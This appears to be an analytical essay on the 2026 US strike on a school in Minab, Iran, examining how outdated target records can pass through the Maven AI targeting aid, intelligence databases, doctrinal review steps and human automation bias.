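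Staff also reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, but this account is unconfirmed and hard to reconcile with CNN's report of repeated warnings. If the warnings came from Maven, staff went ahead despite them. If they came from another system, people could have ignored them there and assumed the intelligence was current because Maven had not flagged it. The first case would be mainly a failure of discipline, while in the second the fault would also involve those who designed the software, trained its users or connected it to the databases.

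Some accounts claim more than this evidence supports. The Pentagon has published no verdict, and Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI alongside bad intelligence, old images and staff cuts, but *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) presents Bloomberg's report as an official verdict. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack, but a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) sees the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

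David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision. He had no published findings to rely on. Former officials told O'Connor in November that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

These statements do not rule out that the software contributed to the strike, because a program can work as designed and still pass on a false record. They also do not show that the strike depended on the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This expansion suggests that its commanders think software can help solve the problem of old records.

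## How an old record passes through an AI targeting aid

Software can flag an old record only if it has the record's date or newer evidence about the place. Without either, it treats what an analyst wrote in 2012 as a description of the building today. Palantir and the Pentagon have published too little about Maven to show exactly what happened to the Minab entry. But the available accounts describe the system's main steps, and a record could lose its date or origin at almost any of them.

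### How records age

A building can change use without changing shape. The workshop that became a clinic kept its walls and roof, so an analyst who checked only the outline would have found nothing new. At Minab, many of the clues were around the building. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that the watchtowers near the school were gone and that someone had cleared ground beside it.

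Fixed buildings also tend to wait longest for a review. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites CNN's sources on the rush to update records before the war. Staff started with "high-tier" targets, mobile ones such as missile launchers and aircraft that most directly threatened American forces. When the bombing began, they had not reached many low-tier entries, some of which relied on ten-year-old intelligence. This order makes sense because a launcher can move within an hour, but it leaves the oldest records for last, and those are the most likely to describe a building that has since changed hands.

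The backlog extended beyond Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the program that became Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

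Some corrections are in the wrong system, like the 2019 note about the Minab school. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one, according to The Decoder. People also reviewed the school building several times without updating its entry. Such a review can make things worse if it renews the date on the record, because the next reader will think someone recently confirmed the building's function.

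The pictures staff used were reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, late enough to show the school's painted walls.

### The old database and its replacement

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) holds what the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) calls foundational military intelligence, the basic facts about other countries' forces and infrastructure. It dates from the 1980s, according to Breaking Defense (2023), and analysts still do much of the data entry by hand. A record might consist of a satellite photo and an Excel spreadsheet, according to ClearanceJobs' *DIA Ramps Up New Database on Foreign Military Capabilities* (2023). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the system could not meet the military's needs.

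In 2018 the DIA began work on a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). It runs in the cloud, automates routine work and covers more subjects, including cyber and space forces. The auditors warned that it would have to take in signals, text and imagery, which no single way of structuring data could handle. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then the DIA's director, said that MARS "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds newer tools, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). An entry that was wrong in MIDB would therefore be wrong in MARS too, unless somebody corrected it during the transfer.

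The replacement is late. In November 2023 Berrier expected a first working version in spring 2024 and full operation in 2025. A year later the agency had delayed full operation to 2026, and MARS was still available only in certain locations, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). The agency was about to put it on the Pentagon's classified network, where many more people could use it. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gives a target of early 2026 and says the DIA will retire MIDB only after that. As of early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have announced that MARS is fully operational.

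So the military probably went to war in Iran with both databases in use. According to Xinhua, both showed warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The Turkish outlet Harici, also relaying CNN, describes these as automated messages inside the database where staff developed targets. This partly explains where the ignored warnings came from. The age of the intelligence was visible in the databases, whether or not Maven showed it. Replacing MIDB sooner would have made it easier to link records and notes, but staff can bypass a warning in MARS as easily as one in MIDB.

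### How many records go stale

A simple model shows how errors build up. Suppose each site changes use at random, at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that a site has not changed after t years is e^(−λt), so a record of age t has a 1 − e^(−λt) chance of being stale. A record's age is the time since somebody last checked what the building was for.

Suppose λ is 0.5 percent, or one site in 200 each year. After seven years λt is 0.035, and the formula gives 3.4 percent, so a list of 1,000 such targets would contain about 34 stale records. The table gives the expected number per 1,000 for other ages, and for a country where buildings change use four times as fast, with both rates invented for illustration.

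| Years since the last real check | Stale records if 0.5% of sites change each year | Stale records if 2% of sites change each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 34 | 131 |
| 10 | 49 | 181 |
| 20 | 95 | 330 |

Real sites change at uneven rates. A runway rarely becomes anything else, but a barracks in a growing town might well do so, and an army that closes bases may give up dozens of buildings in a year. Some of the 34 buildings would be empty and others would hold a different military unit, so a stale record does not necessarily mean that a building is now civilian. The staff would not know which buildings were which.

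The model also gives a reason to check the oldest entries first. Suppose that staff had checked 800 of the 1,000 targets a year ago and had not checked the other 200 for ten years. At the lower rate, about 14 records would be stale, and ten of them would be among the neglected 200. A team with time to check only a fifth of the list could find most of the errors by checking those 200.

### From the database to the map

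Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a program for sorting through drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System around it. According to Defense One, Maven now has many parts, including separate AI models for tasks such as finding objects in satellite imagery, and it also assesses the damage after a strike.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among the data that Maven first collects. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that it also draws on historical databases. A drone video normally includes its recording time. A database entry can have several dates, such as when a satellite took the picture, when an analyst last reviewed the entry and when someone copied it into Maven. Only the date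 of the picture shows how old the evidence is. If the software kept just the copying date, an observation from 2012 would look new. None of the public descriptions of Maven specifies which dates it keeps.

Next the software must work out which pieces of data concern the same place. The Independent explains that the DIA gives every target a "basic encyclopedia" number. Software can match data by that number, by name or by distance. Palantir has not published its matching rules, but in general, matching by location can make an old record look current. Suppose a sensor picked up a genuine military radio signal at the Minab naval base in February 2026. If the software attached it to an entry that still included the school, the school would have looked like an active part of the base.

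Combining sources also makes it harder to see where each fact came from. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for replacing "eight or nine systems" with one display. That surely saves time, but an officer who opened each system separately at least knew which one a fact came from. In a merged display, the officer can tell only if the designers kept the source with each fact and made it easy to find.

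Object detection is used for some targets and not others. Engineers train a model on many pictures in which people have marked the trucks, radars or other objects of interest. Given a new picture, the model draws a box around anything similar and attaches a label and a score. It works from what the picture shows, so the result is as current as the picture. Snow, dense foliage and decoys often cause it to fail, and its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Algorithms also "tend to lose accuracy over time", according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, quoted in Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead*.

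A fixed building may never go through this step. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was already on a list that CENTCOM had compiled over decades. An entry like that can go from the database to a strike list without any model examining a new picture of it.

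The agency that analyzes satellite imagery now puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. Readers apparently get only part of an analysis's origin from the notice, since it could show that a machine produced the analysis without showing that the machine relied on a ten-year-old entry. Information about origin can also be lost entirely by the time somebody asks. When Airwars asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes in which AI had helped identify the targets.

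Maven can then list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The ranking depends on the function code in the record, so a school coded as a naval headquarters would rank as one. Discounting old entries by the chance that they are wrong would hardly change the order. In the illustration above, a seven-year-old record still has a 96.6 percent chance of being right, so its target would lose only 3.4 percent of its value, and an important target would stay near the top. Programmers could keep more outdated entries off the list with a rule that holds back every entry over a certain age until someone has looked at the site.

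The user sees the result on a map, which Manson calls "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. She says its white dots give the elevation, the coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. Her short description doesn't mention a date, though Maven may still show one. But if users have to click through to find it, a dot from a 2012 record looks the same as one from this morning's drone flight. Words such as "verified" also don't show how old a record is. In his office's *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026), Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school was on "lists of verified targets". A planner also needs to know who verified the target, when and from what source.

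According to Klare, the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. But this review can miss an error about what a building is used for. If the report covers only how much of the building is still standing, a half-destroyed clinic coded as a workshop could go back on the list as a half-destroyed workshop.

### What language models do in Maven

Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Users probably reached it through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which is built into Maven and lets people query the data in ordinary language, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarized documents. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts, and considers it an optional addition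 because much of the system predates language models.

Reports conflict on whether Claude recommended targets. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day of the war. Defense One reported that it does not recommend targets directly, which fits the earlier account in The New York Times. These two accounts are more convincing, because The Decoder was summarizing other outlets' reports and may have credited Claude with the output of the whole system. The difference may be small in practice, since a model that only picks out points of interest still affects which places an officer looks at, even if another program makes the target list.

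A summary can easily omit how old a record is. Suppose the file on the invented workshop contains the sentence "Imagery from 2012 shows trucks entering a building assessed as a vehicle repair shop." A language model asked for one line on the site might write "The site is a vehicle repair shop." The model made nothing up, but it left out the date and the hint that an analyst inferred the building's function from some trucks. A human assistant in a hurry might do the same. Users could avoid much of this by having the model give the date and source of every claim, and by checking some of its answers against the file.

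The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic. Other companies, including OpenAI, have taken over its role, and their models will have the same problem if they summarize the same files.

### High confidence in an old picture

Many AI models give a score with each answer, and users can take a high score as a reason to stop checking. The score measures how well a picture fits a label and doesn't account for changes since the satellite took the picture. No public account shows that Maven displayed a score for the school. If it did, the score could have been high and, in a narrow sense, correct. A model that examined a clear picture of the compound from 2013 might have labeled it a military site with 97 percent confidence, and the compound was a military site in 2013.

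Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem either. Engineers call a model well calibrated if the answers it gives with 95 percent confidence are right about 95 percent of the time. To measure this, they need a set of correct answers, and if they take those from the target database, a model that repeats a stale entry will pass. To catch the error, people would have to check current evidence for a sample of sites, which is the slow work the military had been putting off.

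### Copies are not corroboration

Analysts are right to trust a claim more when several sources support it, but how much more depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose a planner, before seeing any evidence, thinks a site is equally likely to be military or civilian, so the odds are 1 to 1. One source reports "military" for 90 percent of military sites and 10 percent of civilian ones. If it reports "military" for this site, the odds become 9 to 1, because that report is nine times as likely for a military site as for a civilian one. If a second, equally accurate source independently reports "military" too, the odds rise ninefold again, to 81 to 1.

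If the other source copied the first, it would have reported "military" whatever the building was. Its report therefore leaves the odds that the site is military at 9 to 1, and the chance that it is civilian at one in ten. A planner who mistakes the copy for an independent source will put that chance at one in 82.

Partial copying is probably more common. An analyst might read the old entry before looking at a new picture, then judge the picture afresh half the time and go along with the entry the other half. After reading the entry as "military", the analyst will agree with it in 95 percent of cases if the site is military and in 55 percent if it is civilian. The analyst's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the site is military by only about 1.7, to roughly 16 to 1.

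Counting copies twice can make a site look military despite good evidence that it is civilian. Suppose an online listing shows a school at the site, and such a listing is 50 times likelier if the site is civilian. If the odds that the site is military start at 9 to 1, the listing lowers the chance to 15 percent. If they start at the mistaken 81 to 1, the chance is still 62 percent, so a planner who saw the listing would wrongly conclude that the site is probably military.

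MARS took over MIDB's entries, so agreement between the two databases proves little. Staff may then copy an entry into a target folder, a language model may summarize the folder, and Maven may show the result as a dot on the map. The two databases, the folder, the summary and the map then look like five sources, though all of them repeat one analyst's judgment. In the Belgrade case, which involved no AI, the list of protected sites similarly repeated the target databases' old address for the embassy. To count such a judgment only once, the software has to store where each item came from and keep that information with every copy.

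### What an aid could detect

The same software could search for conflicts between a record and newer evidence. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument about what AI can do, but the software will find such conflicts only if somebody sets it to look for them.

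In the usual practice that Albergotti's sources described, human reviewers look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike. They ask for a computer vision program to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes only if they notice something odd. But reviewers with outdated information have little reason to find anything odd until they compare an old picture with a new one.

Running the comparison on every fixed target would solve this. The program lines up two pictures of a site, allows for differences in shadow and season, and marks what has changed, such as a new wall or gate. If it flagged 80 percent of the 34 stale records in the earlier list of 1,000 targets, and 10 percent of the rest, it would raise about 124 alarms, 27 of them real, and miss seven stale records. Most would be false alarms, but analysts would have far fewer sites to examine than the full 1,000.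 These rates are again invented, and a real program might do much worse in a desert.

As another check, some targeting experts favor automatically comparing targets with public data from services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person, The Decoder reports. A map listing can be old or in the wrong place, and an enemy could plant a false one, so it should only prompt a closer look. It would still be useful where official lists are weak. A man who used to work at the Pentagon told TribLive that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. CENTCOM has disputed reports that only one person was left on that mission.

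A program can't detect a change that doesn't appear in its data. If the town had opened its clinic without building a wall or a gate, and nobody had put the clinic on a map, the software would have found no conflict with the old record. The same would have happened if the newest available picture had been from 2012. A useful aid would therefore show users whether recent evidence agreed with the record or the aid had found no recent evidence to compare.

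## Which checks before a strike can catch an old record

A reviewer can catch an outdated record only with information that the people who wrote it did not have, such as a recent picture, another agency's reporting or a list of local clinics. American doctrine puts about ten checks between a database entry and an attack. In most of them, reviewers use a target folder that staff built from that same entry, so an old error can pass several reviewers even if they are all careful.

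The most detailed public rules on protected places are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A course outline from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed.

### Developing and vetting the target

Target development usually leaves the most time for research, so analysts can order new pictures or ask other agencies for reports. Under the 2016 rules from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each command must have someone independently review every nomination. The reviewer checks whether the entry meets the required standards and whether analysts have documented it properly. The entry for the invented vehicle workshop that became a clinic would pass, because it is complete and tidy. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports a bold-type warning in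 the rules that carelessness at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States.

The same rules address old records directly by requiring each command to set an age limit for the intelligence behind its targets. Once the intelligence is older than the limit, the target comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. With a limit of one year, the workshop would have come off the list long ago. But the Joint Chiefs let each command choose its own limit, and an analyst could make the entry look current again by glancing at a new picture of the roof.

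Staff can also ignore an age limit on records, as they reportedly ignored the warnings about old intelligence on Iran. CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to The New Arab. If CENTCOM had an age limit, either it was very long or staff ignored it.

Until the limit expires, a target is vetted again only if somebody sees a significant change in its function and reports it to the people who manage the list. The 2019 note about the Minab school, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) also cites from press reports, should have led to a new vetting but apparently never reached them.

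In a crisis, this stage can have less time and fewer people. The Joint Chiefs tell organizations that share the work on target folders to assume that regular intelligence production may stop or slow down. For the most detailed folders, the request must include a statement that each facility is still present or that someone has verified it. A workshop that has become a clinic is still present, so confirming its presence would not reveal the change in use.

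Vetting offers a better chance of finding the error, because the agencies compare the folder with their own intelligence. The CIA, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the National Security Agency each vote on whether the description is accurate, including the target's function and the sources for it. An imagery analyst with a recent picture might notice the clinic's gate, and an analyst monitoring calls might have heard some about patients. An agency with no relevant intelligence or expertise must abstain and explain why. The rules set no minimum number of favorable votes, so a target could go forward with three abstentions and one vote in favor, possibly from the DIA, which manages the database where the entry began.

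Vetting is also slow. The agencies normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets, so a list of 1,000 would take about two years if its 50 batches ran one after another. Commands can ask for an answer within 48 hours or send a longer list, but they have to justify it. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated" and advised commanders not to skip it. In 2018 they called it optional and warned against vetting everything.

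Validation adds little evidence about the building, since the board has only the folder, any agency votes and the commander's aims. A target is validated once for planning and again for attack, so members have a second chance to ask how old the intelligence is. A shorter meeting would probably do little harm, since members rarely have anything new to discuss.

### Screening for protected places

Staff begin the no-strike list by searching the target database, where every facility has a category code. Codes beginning with 496, for example, stand for civilian schools. A school that still has a naval code will not turn up in the search, so the same error that makes it a target also keeps it off the no-strike list.

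Commands must compare the no-strike list with their target lists whenever either changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. Software can do this in seconds, so a faster campaign doesn't have to weaken the comparison. Finding protected places that are missing from the database takes much longer. Other government agencies, allies and aid groups may report them by phone, email or fax. If a place is at risk, staff may add it before they have verified the report. These reports can be independent of the target record, so a letter from the clinic could alert staff to a conflict with that record.

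The 2015 rules also set the order in which analysts search for protected places. If the command already has a target list, analysts use it to direct the search. Otherwise they start with the capital and work down to towns of under 20,000 people. The Minab compound had been on CENTCOM's lists for years, so the buildings in and around it should have been among the first that analysts examined.

NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), has the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, designate the places on its no-strike list. Germany wanted the text to make clear that the Council may list a place for policy reasons, in which case attacking it would not necessarily be illegal. Member governments can contribute what their diplomats know, but they are unlikely to know about a new clinic in a provincial town. American forces might not follow the NATO procedure anyway. In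 a reservation to a later edition of *AJP-3.9*, the United States keeps the right to use its own doctrine in coalition targeting because it defines a target more narrowly.

### The picture behind the damage estimate

Under the rules for estimating collateral damage, commands should make sure before an attack that their imagery is no more than 90 days old. The commander can extend this to 180 days if nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed. Analysts without imagery from the past 90 days must explain the added risk to the commander. They must also look for schools, homes and other civilian buildings missing from the no-strike list.

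But they look for these mainly around the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make other people responsible for identifying the target itself, and the damage analyst only confirms that someone has done so. In the workshop case, an analyst could count the houses across the street on a month-old picture without asking why there were ambulances in the target's yard. The Joint Chiefs say in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so it is odd that the person with the newest picture has no clear duty to question the target. Checking whether the building still looks like the one in the record would probably take a few minutes.

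The pictures that staff reportedly used for Minab were seven years old, far outside these limits. The damage analysts may have had newer ones, or someone may have set the rule aside. Even a recent picture might not have improved the database, because the Joint Chiefs specify that the 90-day rule is not a standard for updating records.

When time is short, a ground controller or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded method that can increase the risk. It is mainly for unexpected targets, where somebody can often see the place.

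### Lawyers, civilian-harm staff and the commander

A legal adviser gives an opinion on each candidate target at validation and may advise the commander again before the attack. Lawyers work mostly from what the intelligence staff give them. They can best catch an old record by asking for the date of the newest evidence about the building's function. A lawyer who is short of time will probably concentrate on the targets that look difficult, and a building recorded as an army workshop does not look difficult.

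Specialists in civilian harm first ask who lives, studies or works in the area. They can use city maps, school lists and contacts with aid groups, so their review depends less on the target record than any other check does. In the 2018 manual, however, the civil-military staff only advise on protected places. The review also needs staff, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress had created for this work.

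The commander sees a short brief on each target and depends on staff to mention any doubts. Two rules should help. Staff must tell the commander or whoever validates targets when an agency has failed to vote, and damage analysts must report old imagery. Without such warnings, a commander has little reason to question the workshop as a target.

The commander also has reasons to keep a doubtful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that removing one target can make a whole list ineffective. That may be true of the last bridge on a supply route, but it also means anyone with doubts about the workshop must argue for changing the plan. For urgent targets such as weapons of mass destruction, commanders may accept more risk to civilians to respond faster.

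### The last look

A target refresh can reveal that a site's use has changed if staff get a new picture and ask what people are doing there. A recent satellite picture would have shown the school at Minab, but CENTCOM officers reportedly created the coordinates without checking the DIA's data against current imagery, according to Just Security. Because the refresh comes late, earlier delays can leave less time for it.

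Someone may also see the target during the attack. The Joint Chiefs want forces to positively identify a target during target development and again before they engage. A pilot circling the workshop might see patients at the gate. But a crew can misidentify a target even after watching it for a long time, as happened at Kunduz. A crew firing a cruise missile at coordinates hundreds of miles away can't see the site unless a drone or another observer is watching it.

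Allies differ on when this identification has to happen. In a reservation to the 2016 NATO doctrine, Italy maintains that only dynamic targets always require it during the execution phase. Under that view, forces could attack a planned target based on an identification made weeks earlier, even though planned targets are the most likely to come from old records.

The table's verdict on each check is based on the rules and on the information each group of reviewers has, because there appear to be no public figures on how often any check catches an error.

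| Check | Information beyond the original record | Can it catch a stale record? | Does speed erode it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | New pictures and reports, if analysts ask for them | Yes, if they look again at the building's use | Yes, badly |
| Vetting | The agencies' own intelligence | Yes, if an agency has recent evidence | Yes, badly |
| Validation | The agencies' votes and the commander's aims | Rarely | A little |
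| No-strike screening | Reports from aid groups, allies and other agencies | Only if the protected place has a correct entry | Little for the comparison, badly for the upkeep |
| Collateral damage estimate | A picture less than 90 days old | Sometimes, but analysts look mainly at the surroundings | Yes |
| Legal review | The law and the rules of engagement | Rarely, unless the lawyer asks for dates | Yes |
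| Civilian-harm review | Maps, school lists and local contacts | Yes | Yes, badly |
| Commander's approval | Warnings from the staff | Rarely | Yes |
| Target refresh | A new picture or other sensor data | Yes, if staff ask about function | Yes, badly |
| Observation during the attack | A live view, if there is one | Sometimes | Yes |

### Why more checks may not help

Suppose 1,000 stale records go through three checks, and each check misses 10 percent of those that reach it. If the checks are independent, 100 stale records get past the first, ten get past the second, and one, or 0.1 percent of the original 1,000, gets past the third.

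If the second and third reviewers rely on the first one's conclusion, they approve whatever the first reviewer approved. All 100 errors remain, so the three checks together still miss 10 percent, and the two extra reviews don't make the people in the building any safer.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without copying one another. Suppose three analysts study recent satellite pictures separately, and 50 of the 1,000 buildings have changed use with no sign visible from above. All three will miss those 50. If each analyst also misses a random 50 of the other 950, each still has a miss rate of 10 percent. All three are very unlikely to miss the same visible change, so about 50 errors remain, or 5 percent. This is fifty times as many as with fully independent checks. A fourth analyst with the same pictures would find almost none of them, but someone with a list of clinics from the health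 ministry might find most of them.

Validation, legal review and the commander's approval often depend on the same folder. They serve other purposes, such as keeping unlawful or useless attacks off the list, but together they may be little better than one check at catching a stale record. A command could find out how much its checks overlap by having each reviewer write down the newest evidence they personally examined about the building.

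### The time needed for 1,000 targets

Independent evidence takes time to find. Suppose 50 reviewers work a 12-hour shift on a list of 1,000 targets. They have 600 hours in total, or 36 minutes for each target. That may be enough to read a target's folder, but a fresh imagery check could take two hours if an analyst has to find a recent picture, compare it with older ones and look for other signs of how people use the building. At that rate, the team could check 300 targets in one shift and would have to leave the other 700.

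If about 34 of the 1,000 records are stale, as in the earlier example of seven-year-old entries, a team that picked 300 targets at random would check about ten of them. Checking the whole list would take 2,000 hours of work, or three and a third shifts for the team. That is a short delay for a list built over years, but if 1,000 new targets kept arriving, the team would fall further behind every day.

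The published claims for Maven imply far less staff time per target. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, according to Airwars. He had also said that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg, using Maven, had outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to approve 1,000 targets in an hour, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If they had a 12-hour shift for the same 1,000 targets, each would get about 14 minutes, or they could do two-hour checks on 120 targets and none on the rest. With the same shift and number of targets, a cell of 2,000 could have spent 24 hours of work on each.

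These comparisons are rough because Whitworth's 1,000 decisions included dismissing targets as well as choosing them, and many of the 2,000 people in 2003 probably did sorting and copying that software now does. Neither claim measures how often anyone noticed that a building had changed use, so they are poor evidence that a small team can check records as well as a large one.

The pace of strikes in Iran was slower than 1,000 targets an hour. American forces made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day, as Harding reports in *AI at war in Iran*. That pace would give the 50 imaginary reviewers 72 minutes for each strike, still too short for a two-hour check. Admiral Cooper promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). His promise does not guarantee that anyone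 checks the record, because a person can make that decision in 72 seconds or after two hours of research.

Defense One argues that the Minab strike shows Maven processed targets faster than people could validate them. It bases this on CENTCOM's apparent failure to check the DIA's entry against the NGA's data. Speed is only one possible cause of that failure. The DIA had missed the change for almost ten years, mostly when there was no wartime pressure to work quickly. Still, haste may well have removed the last good chance to find the mistake.

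### When faster software leaves more time for checking

Supporters of AI targeting aids can argue that software gives people more time to check each target, which is true as long as the target list does not grow too much. Suppose 50 people used to handle 500 targets in a shift, spending 42 minutes preparing each target and 30 minutes checking it. Software then cuts the preparation to two minutes. If the list stays at 500, the team can spend 70 minutes checking each target. If the commander doubles the list, they have 34 minutes for each. Once the list passes 1,125 targets, each one gets less than the original 30 minutes of checking.

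The same happens if commanders cut the staff. With 20 people instead of 50, even the original 500 targets would get only about 27 minutes each. So the reply holds when commanders keep enough reviewers and don't let the list outgrow the time saved. Lists do seem to grow, though. The Independent reported that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists for Iran in the weeks before the war. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defense think tank, told Harding that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

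Spreading the saved time evenly would waste much of it, because 34 minutes is too short for a two-hour check. A team would do better to check some targets properly, and software can help choose them. Two-hour checks on the 124 targets flagged by the hypothetical image-comparison program would take 248 hours of work, well within what the team could do in one shift. They could find about 27 of the 34 stale records, compared with ten from 300 random checks. A program that only produced targets faster, without helping to choose which ones to check, would not provide this gain.

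Commanders can also delay strikes on fixed targets, because a building from the 1980s will almost certainly still be there tomorrow. Surprise is a good reason to hit some fixed sites, such as air defense radars, in the first wave. But commanders could probably have delayed the strike on a supposed naval building in Minab by two hours so that somebody could look at a new picture.

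## How people review machine recommendations

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad target if a computer seems to have checked it already. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to stop looking when it raises no alarm. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

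The main risk from stale records is errors of omission, in which reviewers miss a problem because the software doesn't flag it. Approving a school that software has put on a target list also looks like an error of commission, since the reviewer follows a recommendation. But when the record is stale, everything on the reviewer's screen repeats the old entry, and the evidence against it is in a newer image that nobody has opened. The reviewer can catch the mistake only by looking for that image unprompted, which feels unnecessary when the software shows no warning. CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence, as some reportedly did, would have had little reason to look further.

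The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid and half relied on their instruments alone. When the aid missed something or gave a wrong instruction, the students who had it responded correctly far less often than those without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

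### Experiments with wrong advice

Most of the military research concerns errors of commission. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI program or a human analyst, which the researchers described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

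People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI program, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some background, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. They may be right, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The average participant also got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, about the same as guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice.

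Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent. Only about half of these rounds contained wrong advice. In those, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

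This is fairly reassuring about how future officers handle wrong advice. But as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the study did not test for errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice and so never had to notice a problem unprompted.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The cadets' results suggest that the public makes more errors of this kind than soldiers would. The percentages probably don't carry over to a real headquarters, since cadets are not targeting staff. They looked at each picture for a few seconds in return for a tiny course bonus, while a targeteer may have hours, a full folder and a commander waiting for the list.

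### Why people miss rare errors

Research on visual search is closer to the problem of stale records because it tests whether people notice something that nobody points out. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in displays somewhat like airport X-rays. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, reports that these searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. Wolfe's group thought people who keep finding nothing give up sooner on each display.

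Stale records are likely to be rare too. In the earlier illustration, 34 of 1,000 seven-year-old records were stale. A reviewer who missed 30 percent of them would let about ten through, while one who missed 7 percent would let through two or three.

Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, fruit and other objects. When 2 percent of the displays contained a tool, people missed 31 percent of the tools. A second group, who could correct their previous answer, missed only 10 percent. Many had evidently noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. A button for taking back the last approval would therefore be a simple safeguard for staff who work through targets in seconds, though it would do less for those who take several minutes over each one.

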